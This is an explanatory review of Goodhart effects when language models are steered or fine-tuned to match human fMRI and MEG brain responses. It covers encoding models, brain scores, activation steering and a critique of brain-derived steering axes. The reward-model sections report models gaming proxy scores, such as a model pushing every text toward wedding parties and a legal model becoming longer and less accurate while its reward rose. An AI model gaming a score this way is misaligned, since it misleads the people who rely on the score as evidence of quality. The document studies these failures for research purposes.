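# Goodhart effects when steering language models to match human neural responses

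## Neural recordings, brain scores and activation steering

A language model converts the text it receives into long lists of numbers called activations. These activations predict, imperfectly, the brain activity of people who read or hear the same text. Neuroscientists first used this to study the brain. Some researchers now push a model's activations toward patterns derived from human brain recordings, hoping that the model will then reason or behave more as people do. They are relying on neural similarity as a sign of something else, such as a human-like grasp of meaning. But when researchers optimize the similarity itself, it can rise while the quality it was meant to indicate stays the same or gets worse. When a measure stops tracking what it stood for in this way, the result is called a Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

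### What the recordings measure

A neural response is the activity recorded from a person's brain while they read, listen or solve a problem. Most of the data comes from three non-invasive methods.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects the changes that active neurons cause in the ratio of oxygenated to deoxygenated blood around them. According to Williams and Henson (2018), in *Recent advances in functional neuroimaging analysis for cognitive neuroscience*, it covers the whole brain with a spatial precision of a few millimetres, but can only distinguish changes about a second or more apart. The blood response peaks 5 to 8 seconds after the neurons fire, according to Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*. Their fMRI data were a series of images divided into 3 mm cubes, called voxels, with 50,000 to 60,000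 voxels per person after they excluded everything but grey matter.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage at electrodes on the scalp. The voltage comes from tens of thousands of neurons acting at once and changes as fast as their activity does, so EEG can time neural activity precisely. The fluid and tissue between brain and electrode blur the signal, which makes its origin hard to locate. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields produced by the same electrical activity. Tissue blurs these fields less. Williams and Henson put MEG's spatial resolution at a few centimetres but warn that localization is rarely certain. Schwartz and colleagues used a MEG machine with 306 sensors and averaged its signal into 25-millisecond bins, so a word shown for half a second produced 306 × 20 = 6,120 numbers.

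Cost and speed also affect the choice of recording method. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis (2025) point out in *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* that EEG equipment is portable while MEG is expensive. *Statistical Opportunities in Neuroimaging* (2026) singles out EEG, which it defines to include electrodes placed directly on the brain, as especially valuable for real-time brain–computer interfaces. A closed-loop system needs that speed because it reacts to a person's live response, but fMRI is fast enough for an open-loop system, which works from stored recordings.

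### From a recording to a brain score

An encoding model is a regression that predicts a neural response from a language model's activations. To build one, a researcher has a person listen to several hours of stories in a scanner, then gives the same stories to the language model and records the activations of one layer at each word. In a small model that layer might have 768 units, so each word is represented by 768 numbers.

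The researcher has to resample the word-by-word activations to the scanner's rate and add delayed copies to account for the slow blood response. *Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations* (Antonello, Turek et al., 2021) used delays of 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, which would give 3,072 predictors per image for 768 units. The number of images is limited. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, 2024) used the largest public dataset of its kind, which has 11,543 images per participant from 6.4 hours of listening.

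With so many predictors, an ordinary regression would fit the noise. Ridge regression, which the survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023) describes as the common choice, adds a penalty on large weights. For each voxel it finds the weights w that minimize

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where y is the voxel's response over time, X is the table of predictors and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The language model itself does not change at this stage.

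To test w, the researcher uses it to predict the voxel's response to a story left out of the fitting, then correlates the prediction with the actual recording. That correlation is the raw brain score, also called "neural predictivity" or "brain alignment". Raw scores tend to be low. For ridge models fitted to one person each, *Estimating Brain Activity with High Spatial and Temporal Resolution* (2025) reports an average of 0.074 over the MEG sensors near the temporal lobe and 0.267 over the top quarter of fMRI locations.

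Part of the shortfall is noise that no model could predict, since a person's recordings differ even when they hear the same story again. Researchers use such repetitions to estimate a noise ceiling, the highest score a model could reach on the data, and divide the raw score by it. For example, a voxel with a raw correlation of 0.15 and a ceiling of 0.30 has a normalized score of 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5. The model reaches half of the attainable correlation but explains only a quarter of the predictable variance (0.0225 / 0.09), because explained variance is the square of the correlation.

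The normalized score also depends heavily on the estimated ceiling. If the estimate had been 0.20, the same prediction would have scored 0.75. Moussa and colleagues therefore kept only voxels with a ceiling above 0.4, which left 30,000 to 50,000 per person, and averaged the normalized scores within each region.

Laboratories correct scores differently, with some stating the ceiling as a correlation and others as a share of variance. If the 0.30 in the example were a share of variance, the best possible correlation would be its square root, about 0.55, and the normalized score would drop to 0.27. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) recommend a square-root correction that accounts for the repeatability of both the responses and the fitted mapping. They also recommend reporting how well one brain predicts another. That figure is typically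 lower than a ceiling computed within one person, so a model can match a given brain as closely as other people's brains do and still score well below that ceiling.

### Activation steering

Activation steering alters a model's output while the model is running, with no retraining. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the activations h with

h′ = h + αu

where u is a vector of length 1, the direction of the push, and α is a number that sets its size. The later layers then compute on h′, and the probabilities of the next words shift accordingly. One common way to find u is to run the model on two sets of texts that differ in a single respect, say formal and casual letters, average the activations over each set, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length 1.

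Fine-tuning gradually adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, and the changes remain after training. Steering changes a layer's activations but not the weights, so setting α to zero restores the original model. Doubling α doubles the change to that layer's activations, though not necessarily the effect on the text. A large enough change takes the activations outside the range that later layers received in training, and the output tends to become repetitive or incoherent.

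An encoding model can supply the steering direction. Leaving aside the delays, it predicts a voxel's response as w·h plus a constant, so adding αu to h changes the prediction by α(w·u). The change is greatest when u points along w. Steering in that direction raises the predicted response in proportion to α for any text, but no new recording confirms that a person's brain would respond that way. This steering doesn't change the brain score, because a correlation ignores a constant shift. To raise the score, the steering has to vary with the text or act on a layer before the one being scored.

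### A measure and a target

Goodhart, once Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, formulated his law for monetary policy in "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", which the Reserve Bank of Australia lists in the proceedings of a July 1975 conference in Sydney. The original wording, which the abstract of Goodhart (2006) repeats, is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". McIntyre (2000) cites an encyclopaedia's explanation of the mechanism Goodhart had in mind, which is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets, so a rule that restricts one type drives business into another.

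The popular version of Goodhart's law is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of British universities (Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*) and drew on an essay by Keith Hoskin from the year before. Her version is broader than Goodhart's and more absolute, because it lacks his "tend to", a qualification worth keeping for brain data.

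A researcher who ranks a dozen finished models by brain score is using the score as a measure. The models weren't built to score well, so a high score is some evidence about how they represent language. The strength of that evidence is debatable, because features of a text that have little to do with meaning can also raise a score. In *Linguistics and human brain*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) interpret high scores as a sign that the models capture dimensions relevant to human language processing, and ask for behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence before anyone claims a shared mechanism.

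The same researcher might then try a hundred steering directions on one model and keep whichever gives the highest score, regardless of how it does so. The formula and recordings have not changed, but the score has become a neural target, a quantity computed from neural responses that steering or fine-tuning is set to increase. Among the finished models, a high score may well have gone with a human-like grasp of language, but nothing in the selection procedure preserves that association. It becomes more likely to break down as the researcher applies more optimization pressure by taking larger steps, trying more candidates or training for more rounds.

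### From comparing models to altering them

For years, researchers mainly took word and sentence vectors from existing models and measured how well they predicted fMRI or MEG recordings. Schwartz and colleagues found few earlier studies that used brain activity to modify the representations. In one, from 2014, Fyshe and colleagues built word vectors under the constraint that they also predict brain activity well.

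Schwartz and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict brain recordings of people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel, 5,176 words shown one at a time. They added a linear layer that predicted the recordings from BERT's output, trained that layer alone at first, and then trained it together with all of BERT's weights. They tested whether the predicted activity for 20 held-out moments was closer to the true recording than to a recording of 20 other moments. The fine-tuned model did better than unmodified BERT in many voxels, particularly in language areas. A BERT tuned on one participant also predicted the others better, so what it had learned was not all specific to that person. But when they averaged explained variance over all voxels instead of using the 20-moment test, the fine-tuned model did worse than unmodified BERT because of overfitting.

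Schwartz and colleagues also checked whether the tuning had damaged BERT's language skills, using GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. Most scores changed little. The version trained first on MEG rose from 61.0 to 65.4 on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, while the version trained on all participants' data at once fell from 93.0 to 91.6 on sentiment classification. They concluded that the tuning did no harm and left open whether it helped. They compared the tuned versions with standard BERT but not with a BERT tuned on scrambled recordings, so the small gains cannot be attributed to the brain data.

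Other groups have used EEG. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe CogAlign, a network that learns from text, EEG and eye-tracking data and applies what it has learned to texts without recordings.

Moussa and colleagues fine-tuned three speech models of about 90 million parameters each (Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the encoder half of Whisper) to reproduce the fMRI responses of eight people listening to stories. They tuned a separate copy of each model for each listener. In brain regions that help process meaning, the normalized score on held-out data rose by about 30% for Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT but did not rise significantly for Whisper. As a scrambled control, they also tuned on fMRI recordings shuffled in blocks so that they no longer matched the audio. This lowered the score, as did tuning on the representations of a larger speech model.

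The tuned models also improved on tasks that were not part of the training, including speech recognition and the identification of phonemes and words, but not on emotion recognition. The share of the brain score due to low-level properties of the sound fell in all three models, whereas one would expect it to rise if a model had found a shortcut to the target. This is good evidence that optimizing a neural target need not produce a Goodhart effect, but the optimization pressure was moderate. The brain data amounted to less than 0.7% of the original training data, and training stopped once the error on two held-out stories no longer fell. Activation steering has no such built-in limit, because the researcher sets the steering strength directly.

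## How a neural target can separate from human intention

Four steps separate a person's intention from a brain score, and an error can enter at each. Suppose a tenant wants a landlord to repair the heating and asks a language model for a letter. The tenant reads the draft in a scanner, and a researcher steers the model toward whatever raises its brain score. The steps lead from the tenant's intention (a working heater) to a brain state during reading, then to a recording of that state, to an encoding model's prediction of the recording, and to a score for how well the prediction matches the recording.

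The brain state reflects much more than the intention. A draft full of insults might hold the tenant's attention and produce a strong, predictable response, yet delay the repair. Language models also match only part of the brain closely. The strongest ones explain close to 100% of the explainable variance in responses to sentences, but only in the language network, the regions that specialize in language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that this network "is not the whole mind". A near-perfect match there could miss whatever other regions contribute to wanting a repair and planning for it.

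The recording also introduces errors, because an fMRI signal changes when a person moves or breathes. If the tenant shifts position at the end of each page, activations that mark page endings will predict part of the recording. The encoding model, trained on a limited set of stories, may have learned to associate long words with a strong response. Steering toward longer words would then raise the predicted response whether or not the tenant's actual response rose. The score combines thousands of voxels into one number, so a gain in regions that process the shapes of letters can outweigh a loss in regions that process meaning.

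Even modest errors compound along such a chain. If each link correlated at 0.8 with the one before it and the errors were independent, the score would correlate with the intention at only about 0.41 (0.8⁴).

### Four forms of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects, which often occur together. The following neural examples are hypothetical and show how each effect could arise.

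A regressional effect occurs because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Suppose a researcher tries 100 steering directions, scores them all on the same noisy recordings and keeps the highest. Part of the winner's lead will be luck. To see how much, let

M = G + E

where M is the score, G is how well the steered outputs serve the person's intention, and E is the error. Assume that G and E are independent and normally distributed around 0, with variances of 1 and 3. M then has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected M is about 5.0. Only a quarter of the variance in M comes from G, so the winner's expected G is a quarter of 5.0, or about 1.25. A researcher who could observe G and choose by it would get 2.5. These figures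 are an illustration and describe no real experiment.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. The selection still helps, because 1.25 is better than the average of 0 for a random direction. For this reason, some people doubt that the regressional form belongs under Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online post, objects that any natural definition that includes it becomes very broad. In neural steering, a researcher can deal with a regressional shortfall by discounting the score, whereas the other forms can make further optimization harmful.

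An extremal effect occurs when optimization pushes a system into conditions where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, this can happen because the measure rests on a simplified rule that was accurate only in the range people had observed, or because the system behaves differently outside that range.

Steering offers a simple illustration, again with invented numbers. Let the score grow in proportion to the step size a, and let the benefit to the person be

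a − a²/8

At a = 1 the benefit is 0.875, having risen almost as much as the score, so a researcher who tested only small steps would see little sign of trouble. The benefit peaks at 2 when a = 4, returns to 0 at a = 8, and falls to −2.5 at a = 10, while the score keeps rising.

A causal Goodhart effect occurs when the intervention breaks the connection that made the measure informative. Among trained models, those that predict the next word better also predict neural responses better, so skill at prediction may raise both a model's brain score and the quality of its answers. Steering that raises the score directly leaves that skill unchanged. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher changing students' grades, which does not improve their learning.

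*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes a test of how far such manipulation could go. The researchers give a language model an example of fMRI values for 14 brain regions and have it write its own values for 300 decisions in a task that people performed in a scanner. They then correlate the model's values with the human recordings. A high correlation would show that a model can match the recordings by producing plausible numbers, without any human-like representation behind them.

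Strengthening an internal marker of a skill can fail to improve the skill, as an experiment without brain data shows. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) steered a 12-billion-parameter model along each of three candidate reasoning features. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. The features may accompany reasoning without causing it, but steering too strongly could also have lowered accuracy. The experiment was small and supplementary.

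The adversarial form of Goodhart's law requires someone with goals of their own. A company that sells "brain-aligned" models could train them on the public recordings its customers use to evaluate them. A participant could also work against the researcher. Someone paid more for higher scores might learn to produce the right response while ignoring what the letter said. People have some control over what their recordings reveal, since decoders that reconstruct the gist of heard speech from fMRI work only with the person's cooperation, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*

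### Why steering leaves the fitted range

Researchers fit an encoding model on activations that occupy only a small part of the available space. In a model with 768 units, these activations seem to concentrate near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions. Standard steering adds the same vector to every activation, which moves each one in a straight line and eventually off the surface. Each unit may still have an ordinary value, even though no story ever produced that combination of values.

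The encoding model cannot detect this, because its linear formula has no term for distance from the data. Its prediction changes by α(w·u) however large α becomes. *Why Steering Works* (2026) bases its analysis on the assumption that the language model's outputs also become less reliable as activations move off the manifold.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides some experimental support, using simple questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line moved the model's answers along paths far from its natural behaviour, while steering along the curve of the activations kept them close to it. Open-ended text may have a less regular geometry than the days of the week.

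Steering vectors differ in how strongly they can be applied before a model's outputs degenerate. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), raising the strength of one vector from 6 to 8 increased the rate of the intended behaviour from 70% to 92%, but it also increased the share of degenerate outputs from 1% to 21%. Another vector reached 100% at strength 8 with no degenerate outputs. Someone who tracked only the intended behaviour would have chosen strength 8 for both vectors.

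### When optimization stops helping and when it does harm

Under strong optimization, the frequency of very large errors (the tail of the distribution) matters more than the size of a typical error. Errors of five standard deviations are extremely rare under a normal distribution but far more common under a power law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same model, M = G + E with independent errors, to work out what happens to G as selection by M becomes stricter.

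When G and the error E are both normally distributed, G keeps rising, though its correlation with M among the top candidates fades very slowly to zero. When G has a maximum and the errors follow an exponential distribution, G rises to a plateau, and further optimization is useless but harmless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law. When G has a maximum and the errors follow a power law, G rises at first and then falls, which they call a strong Goodhart's law. G falls because an enormous M almost certainly comes from an enormous E. The score then carries almost no information about G, so the candidate's expected G is no better than that of a random candidate. If G has the heavier tail, however, a high M remains an excellent sign of a high G.

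Harm in the strong case therefore means losing an earlier gain. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) also proves that when errors are independent and heavy-tailed, the benefit returns to its starting level and goes no lower. The result can be worse than the starting point only if the errors depend on G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst outputs have the heaviest error tails, so strict selection favours them and expected G falls without limit. Something similar could happen in neural steering if incoherent text made the encoding model extrapolate and occasionally received an extreme score.

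Dependence between the error and the goal G is not enough to cause harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that when both are normally distributed, G can still rise without limit, even as the correlation between G and the score M disappears among the top candidates. Expected G is then linear in M, so if a higher score goes with a higher G before optimization, it continues to do so. In a second example, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be large when G is small, and optimizing M lowers expected G from its average of 1 toward its minimum of 0.

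It is unclear which of these cases applies to brain scores. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score a language model's outputs, and found that the scores of 16,000 generated texts were roughly normally distributed. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but does not prove it. A brain score is a correlation, so it cannot exceed 1, whereas a predicted voxel response has no such bound. But a bounded score gives only partial protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note, more speculatively, that a large error can also arise when the score is ordinary and G is extremely low.

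They also estimate how selective a researcher can be when errors have thick tails. If the score M and the goal G correlate at 0.9, selecting less than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These correlations are between the score and the goal, and are not brain scores.

Feedback may produce such tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose user's preferences drift toward whatever the system shows. Their measure underestimated the drift but had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Out of 100,000 settings, the one with the highest measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the best setting scored 56,539.

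### Measured curves for reward models

The most detailed measurements of over-optimization come from reward models, which, like encoding models, learn to predict a human response from limited data. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs, then scores new outputs. Developers either use reinforcement learning to optimize a language model for that score, or generate n outputs and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n.

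In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed more ratings than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels and optimized language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score, which they called the gold score, rose at first and then fell.

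They measured optimization pressure by a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the probabilities of different outputs have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

d(b − cd)

with constants b and c fitted to the data. This has the same shape as a − a²/8. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline. They attribute it mainly to extremal effects, because regressional effects with normal errors would only have slowed the rise. Since a model played the part of the human raters, the experiment leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people intend.

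*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to it. Correcting for answer length, a known shortcut, did not remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse. Correcting a brain score for one known confound might likewise leave others for the model to exploit.

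*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models to satisfy written checklists for medical answers and scored the models on a different medical test. The two scores rose together until about step 240 of training, when the test score peaked at 31.2%. The test score then declined through step 600, while the checklist score climbed to 72%. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the test score dropped 22 points from its peak.

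The decline can also start early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions for 476 steps. Between steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously gotten wrong. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

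Over-optimization can also produce stranger output. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the story of a GPT model trained to maximize a score for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored exceptionally well, and the model eventually steered its text toward a wedding party whatever the prompt.

Khalaf and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, besides rising and then falling, true quality can improve throughout as optimization increases, decline from the start, or decline before it improves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case of harmless error, in which the score overrates every output by the same amount, so the ranking stays correct and best-of-n does no damage. The damage depends on how the error varies among the outputs that optimization favours. None of these experiments used a neural target, so they cannot be used to predict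 where a brain score would peak, or whether it would peak at all.

### Telling Goodhart effects from other failures

Noise in the recordings lowers the correlation between a score and the goal across all candidates, even before any optimization. Repeated recordings can reduce this noise. It contributes to a Goodhart effect only when someone selects candidates whose scores it happened to raise.

Overfitting is harder to separate from Goodhart's law, because both Gao and colleagues and El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard it as a special case in which performance on a finite sample is the proxy and performance on new data is the goal. The distinction is still useful for neural steering, because held-out recordings can expose overfitting but may miss other Goodhart effects. When Schwartz and colleagues' tuned BERT explained less variance in held-out recordings than the original model, the neural target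 itself had failed to improve. A more troubling result would be a brain score that rises on new recordings and new people while the model's outputs become less useful.

Conditions can also change for reasons unrelated to optimization, such as a tired participant or new texts from a different genre. Running the unsteered model under the same conditions helps detect these changes, because they should affect it too. A gap that widens with the step size or the number of candidates, while everything else stays the same, is evidence of an effect of optimization. *Rubric Dropout* used a medical test that differed from the training questions, but it used the same test at steps 240 and 600, so the change in questions cannot explain the decline between those steps.

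*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the relationship between the proxy and an independent measure of quality before optimizing, then measuring it again afterward on the same reference. If the relationship weakens while the average score rises, that is evidence of a Goodhart effect. This procedure would also work for neural targets.

### Limits on optimization pressure

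The simplest remedy is to take small steps. In the example above, any step below a = 4 avoids the decline, but a researcher who sees only the score can't find that number. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that people currently tune steering strength ad hoc. Some methods adjust it automatically. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) compares each prompt's activation with a reference set, weakens the steering for unusual prompts and switches it off for any that lie beyond the whole set. The method checks the activation before steering, so the steered activation may still be out of range.

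In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of the small step is a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. If one output in a thousand scores a million, it adds a thousand to the average, but the KL divergence stays small because the other 999 outputs are unchanged.

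Early stopping works only if the researcher uses the right measure to decide when to stop. Moussa and colleagues used held-out stories, which protect against overfitting to the recordings. But detecting a brain score that no longer tracks intention requires an independent measure, such as people's judgement of whether the output did what they wanted. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the best stopping point, requires true scores as well as proxy scores for a sample of outputs.

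Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI should accept a principled limit on optimization. They consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default under heavy optimization pressure. The theorems they cite show that this form can occur, but not how common it is. The light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured in reward models suggest a milder outcome, at least for those models.

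Researchers could also update the measure by scanning people as they read the steered outputs, refitting the encoding model, and steering with the new version. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning implies that repeating this process would reduce extremal effects but not regressional ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models slows over-optimization, with diminishing returns. For neural targets, each round would also require more scanning.

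Ensembles reduce the influence of any single model's errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes using them to estimate reward uncertainty, so that optimization can avoid outputs on which the models disagree. Averaging the models' scores also helps when their errors are independent. Averaging three such scores in the regressional example would reduce the error variance from 3 to 1 and raise the winner's expected G from 1.25 to about 1.8. If all three encoding models had learned the same confound, averaging would not remove it, and the models would still agree.

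Quantilization picks a candidate at random from the top portion, say the best 10 of 100, instead of always picking the best one. It relies on an observation in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that typical outputs avoid extremal effects. No candidate becomes more than ten times as likely as in the original pool, so a harmful output with a one in 10,000 chance before would have at most a one in 1,000 chance afterwards. Where noise is the only problem, quantilization gains less than picking the best candidate. In the regressional example, expected G would be about 0.9 rather than 1.25. Quantilization also offers little protection if most of the 100 steering directions already push activations out of range, because a random draw from the top 10 will probably do so too.

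## Steering along fixed directions derived from brain recordings

Some researchers use brain recordings once to find a steering direction, then keep it fixed. They may vary the layer and the strength α, but they don't keep adjusting the model to raise a brain score. This avoids the repeated optimization that produced the over-optimization curves for reward models. By contrast, Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, push activations toward greater similarity with fMRI responses.

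Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple proposed the idea before the experiments, in a Manifund funding proposal titled *activation vector steering with bci*. They suggested linking people's fMRI responses to a language model's activations with a simple mapping, then steering the model toward the brain states of particular people. They sought about $244,000, but one funder later reported that they had not started because they had not raised the minimum.

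### How Andric built the axes

Andric (2025), in *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, used MEG recordings of 12 people listening to 60 stories in Chinese. The first step was to measure phase locking, the tendency of two sensors' signals to oscillate in step. If the two signals have phases φ₁ and φ₂ at each of N moments, their phase-locking value is

|(1/N) Σ exp(i(φ₁ − φ₂))|

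The value is 1 when the gap between the phases stays constant and close to 0 when the gap varies at random. Andric computed it for signals of 4 to 8 cycles per second, in two-second windows starting every half second, and compressed each window's values into 128 numbers. Each window usually spans several spoken words, and Andric assigned it to the word that had begun most recently.

Andric next built a word atlas, a table that gives each word a typical pattern of phase locking. To fill it, Andric trained a ridge regression to predict the recorded patterns from three features of the text: how common the word is, its part of speech, and its embedding change, which reflects how much a GPT model's representation shifts at that word. Andric then averaged these predictions, rather than the recorded patterns, for each word, first within each listener and then across all 12. This reduces noise, but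 the atlas lacks any part of the brain's response that the three features could not predict. Two words with the same frequency, part of speech and average embedding change would get much the same entry, even if their meanings were very different.

Andric then used independent component analysis (ICA), which splits data into components that vary as independently as possible, to extract 20 axes, a number set in advance. Axis 15 had a correlation of 0.51 with the logarithm of word frequency across 13,632 words. Other axes separated function words from content words, nouns from verbs, and animate from inanimate things.

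Finally, Andric had TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, process the same stories, and fitted a second ridge regression, called the adapter, to predict each word's position on the axes from the model's activations h:

f(h) = Wh + b

The adapter's predictions for axis 15 correlated with the atlas at 0.46 on held-out words. The steering direction is the row of W for axis 15, scaled to length 1. Andric added it at layer 4, 11 or 20, with strengths of −5, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 5, and generated four texts for each of 50 prompts at each strength, for a total of 1,400 texts per direction and layer.

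### The shift in word frequency at layer 11

Andric compared the brain axis with three other directions at layer 11. The first was an Activation Addition (ActAdd) vector, the average activation for the 50 most frequent words minus the average for the 50 least frequent. The second was a text probe, a regression trained to predict word frequency without brain data. The third was random. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, which here is the difference between the averages for texts steered in the positive and negative directions, divided by the standard deviation within the two groups.

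| Direction | Shift in word frequency (d) | Shift in perplexity (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain axis 15 | 0.92 | −0.22 |
| ActAdd vector | 1.67 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Text probe | −0.30 | 0.45 |
| Random | −0.02 | not reported |

If word frequency is normally distributed in both groups, a d of 0.92 means that a text steered up has a higher word frequency than a text steered down about 74% of the time. For the ActAdd vector, the figure is 88%.

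Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower values usually indicate more fluent writing. Common words are easier to predict, so using more of them should lower perplexity by itself. Word frequency can't fully explain the brain axis's advantage, because the ActAdd vector raised it more without significantly lowering perplexity. But repetitive text also has low perplexity, and Andric reports no human ratings of fluency.

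Andric takes the text probe's failure as evidence that brain recordings isolate causal structure that a probe trained on text alone does not capture. The problem with this argument is that probes often make poor steering vectors. A probe is fitted to detect a property, so it gives little weight to units that vary a lot for other reasons. A difference of averages does not account for that variation. Suppose frequent and rare words differ by 10 in one unit and by 1 in another, and that the variance within each group is 100 in the first unit and 1 in the second. The difference of averages is (10, 1). If the units vary independently, the best linear detector divides each difference by its variance, giving (0.1, 1). The two directions come from the same words, but their cosine is only 0.2.

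Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three models, for truthfulness and sentiment. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for detection was. If word frequency behaves similarly, the ActAdd vector is a more important comparison for the brain axis than the text probe is. The ActAdd vector moved word frequency almost twice as far as the brain axis did, without using any MEG data. It remains unexplained why the brain axis, which is also a regression weight, moved frequency in the intended direction when the text probe did not.

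The cosine between the brain axis and the ActAdd vector was 0.0104. Andric infers that TinyLlama represents frequency in more than one subspace, and that the brain data leads to a more naturalistic one. But *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) notes that random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, the width of TinyLlama's layers, are nearly orthogonal. Their cosines have a standard deviation of about 1/√2048, or 0.022, so 0.0104 is typical of two unrelated directions. Both vectors do shift word frequency, which supports the idea that there are several ways to produce the same effect, but the cosine can't show that one of them is more brain-like.

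### How much the brain data contribute

Andric rebuilt the atlas several times, leaving out one text feature each time. When embedding change was left out, the main axes still correlated at 0.82 to 0.95 with the originals, so they depend little on the GPT model's representations. When word frequency was left out, the correlation for axis 15 fell to 0.19. Andric therefore calls this axis "supervised rather than emergent", meaning that the regression received word frequency as an input and ICA recovered it as an axis.

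The evidence is better that the animacy axis reflects the recordings, because Andric put no animacy label into the atlas. Words for animate and inanimate things still differed on it (d = 0.53) after corrections for frequency, length and predictability. But steering along this axis at layer 11 changed the share of animate words in the text by only d = 0.17.

A scrambled control would help separate what the brain recordings contribute from what the text features contribute. Andric could pair the MEG recordings with the wrong words, then rebuild the atlas, axes and adapter. The regression can only produce weighted combinations of text features, so a frequency axis might well appear with scrambled recordings too. Andric reports no such test, though Moussa and colleagues ran a similar one for fine-tuning.

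Random directions are no substitute for a control built from scrambled data. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in the model Qwen3-14B. At matched side effects, it outperformed all 320 random directions. They then built 320 more directions from the same pairs of texts, randomly swapping which text in each pair counted as the positive example. Four of these outperformed the original vector, so it missed the significance threshold they had set in advance. The test was hard to pass partly because a quarter of the swapped directions still had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. An axis built from scrambled MEG data could resemble the real one in the same way, so the cosine between them would matter as much as the steering results.

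Andric also looked for the text features in fMRI recordings from the same dataset. The evidence for a link to the brain is weak, since word frequency correlated with the recordings at 0.082, against 0.073 expected by chance, and the result depended on the assumed timing of the blood response.

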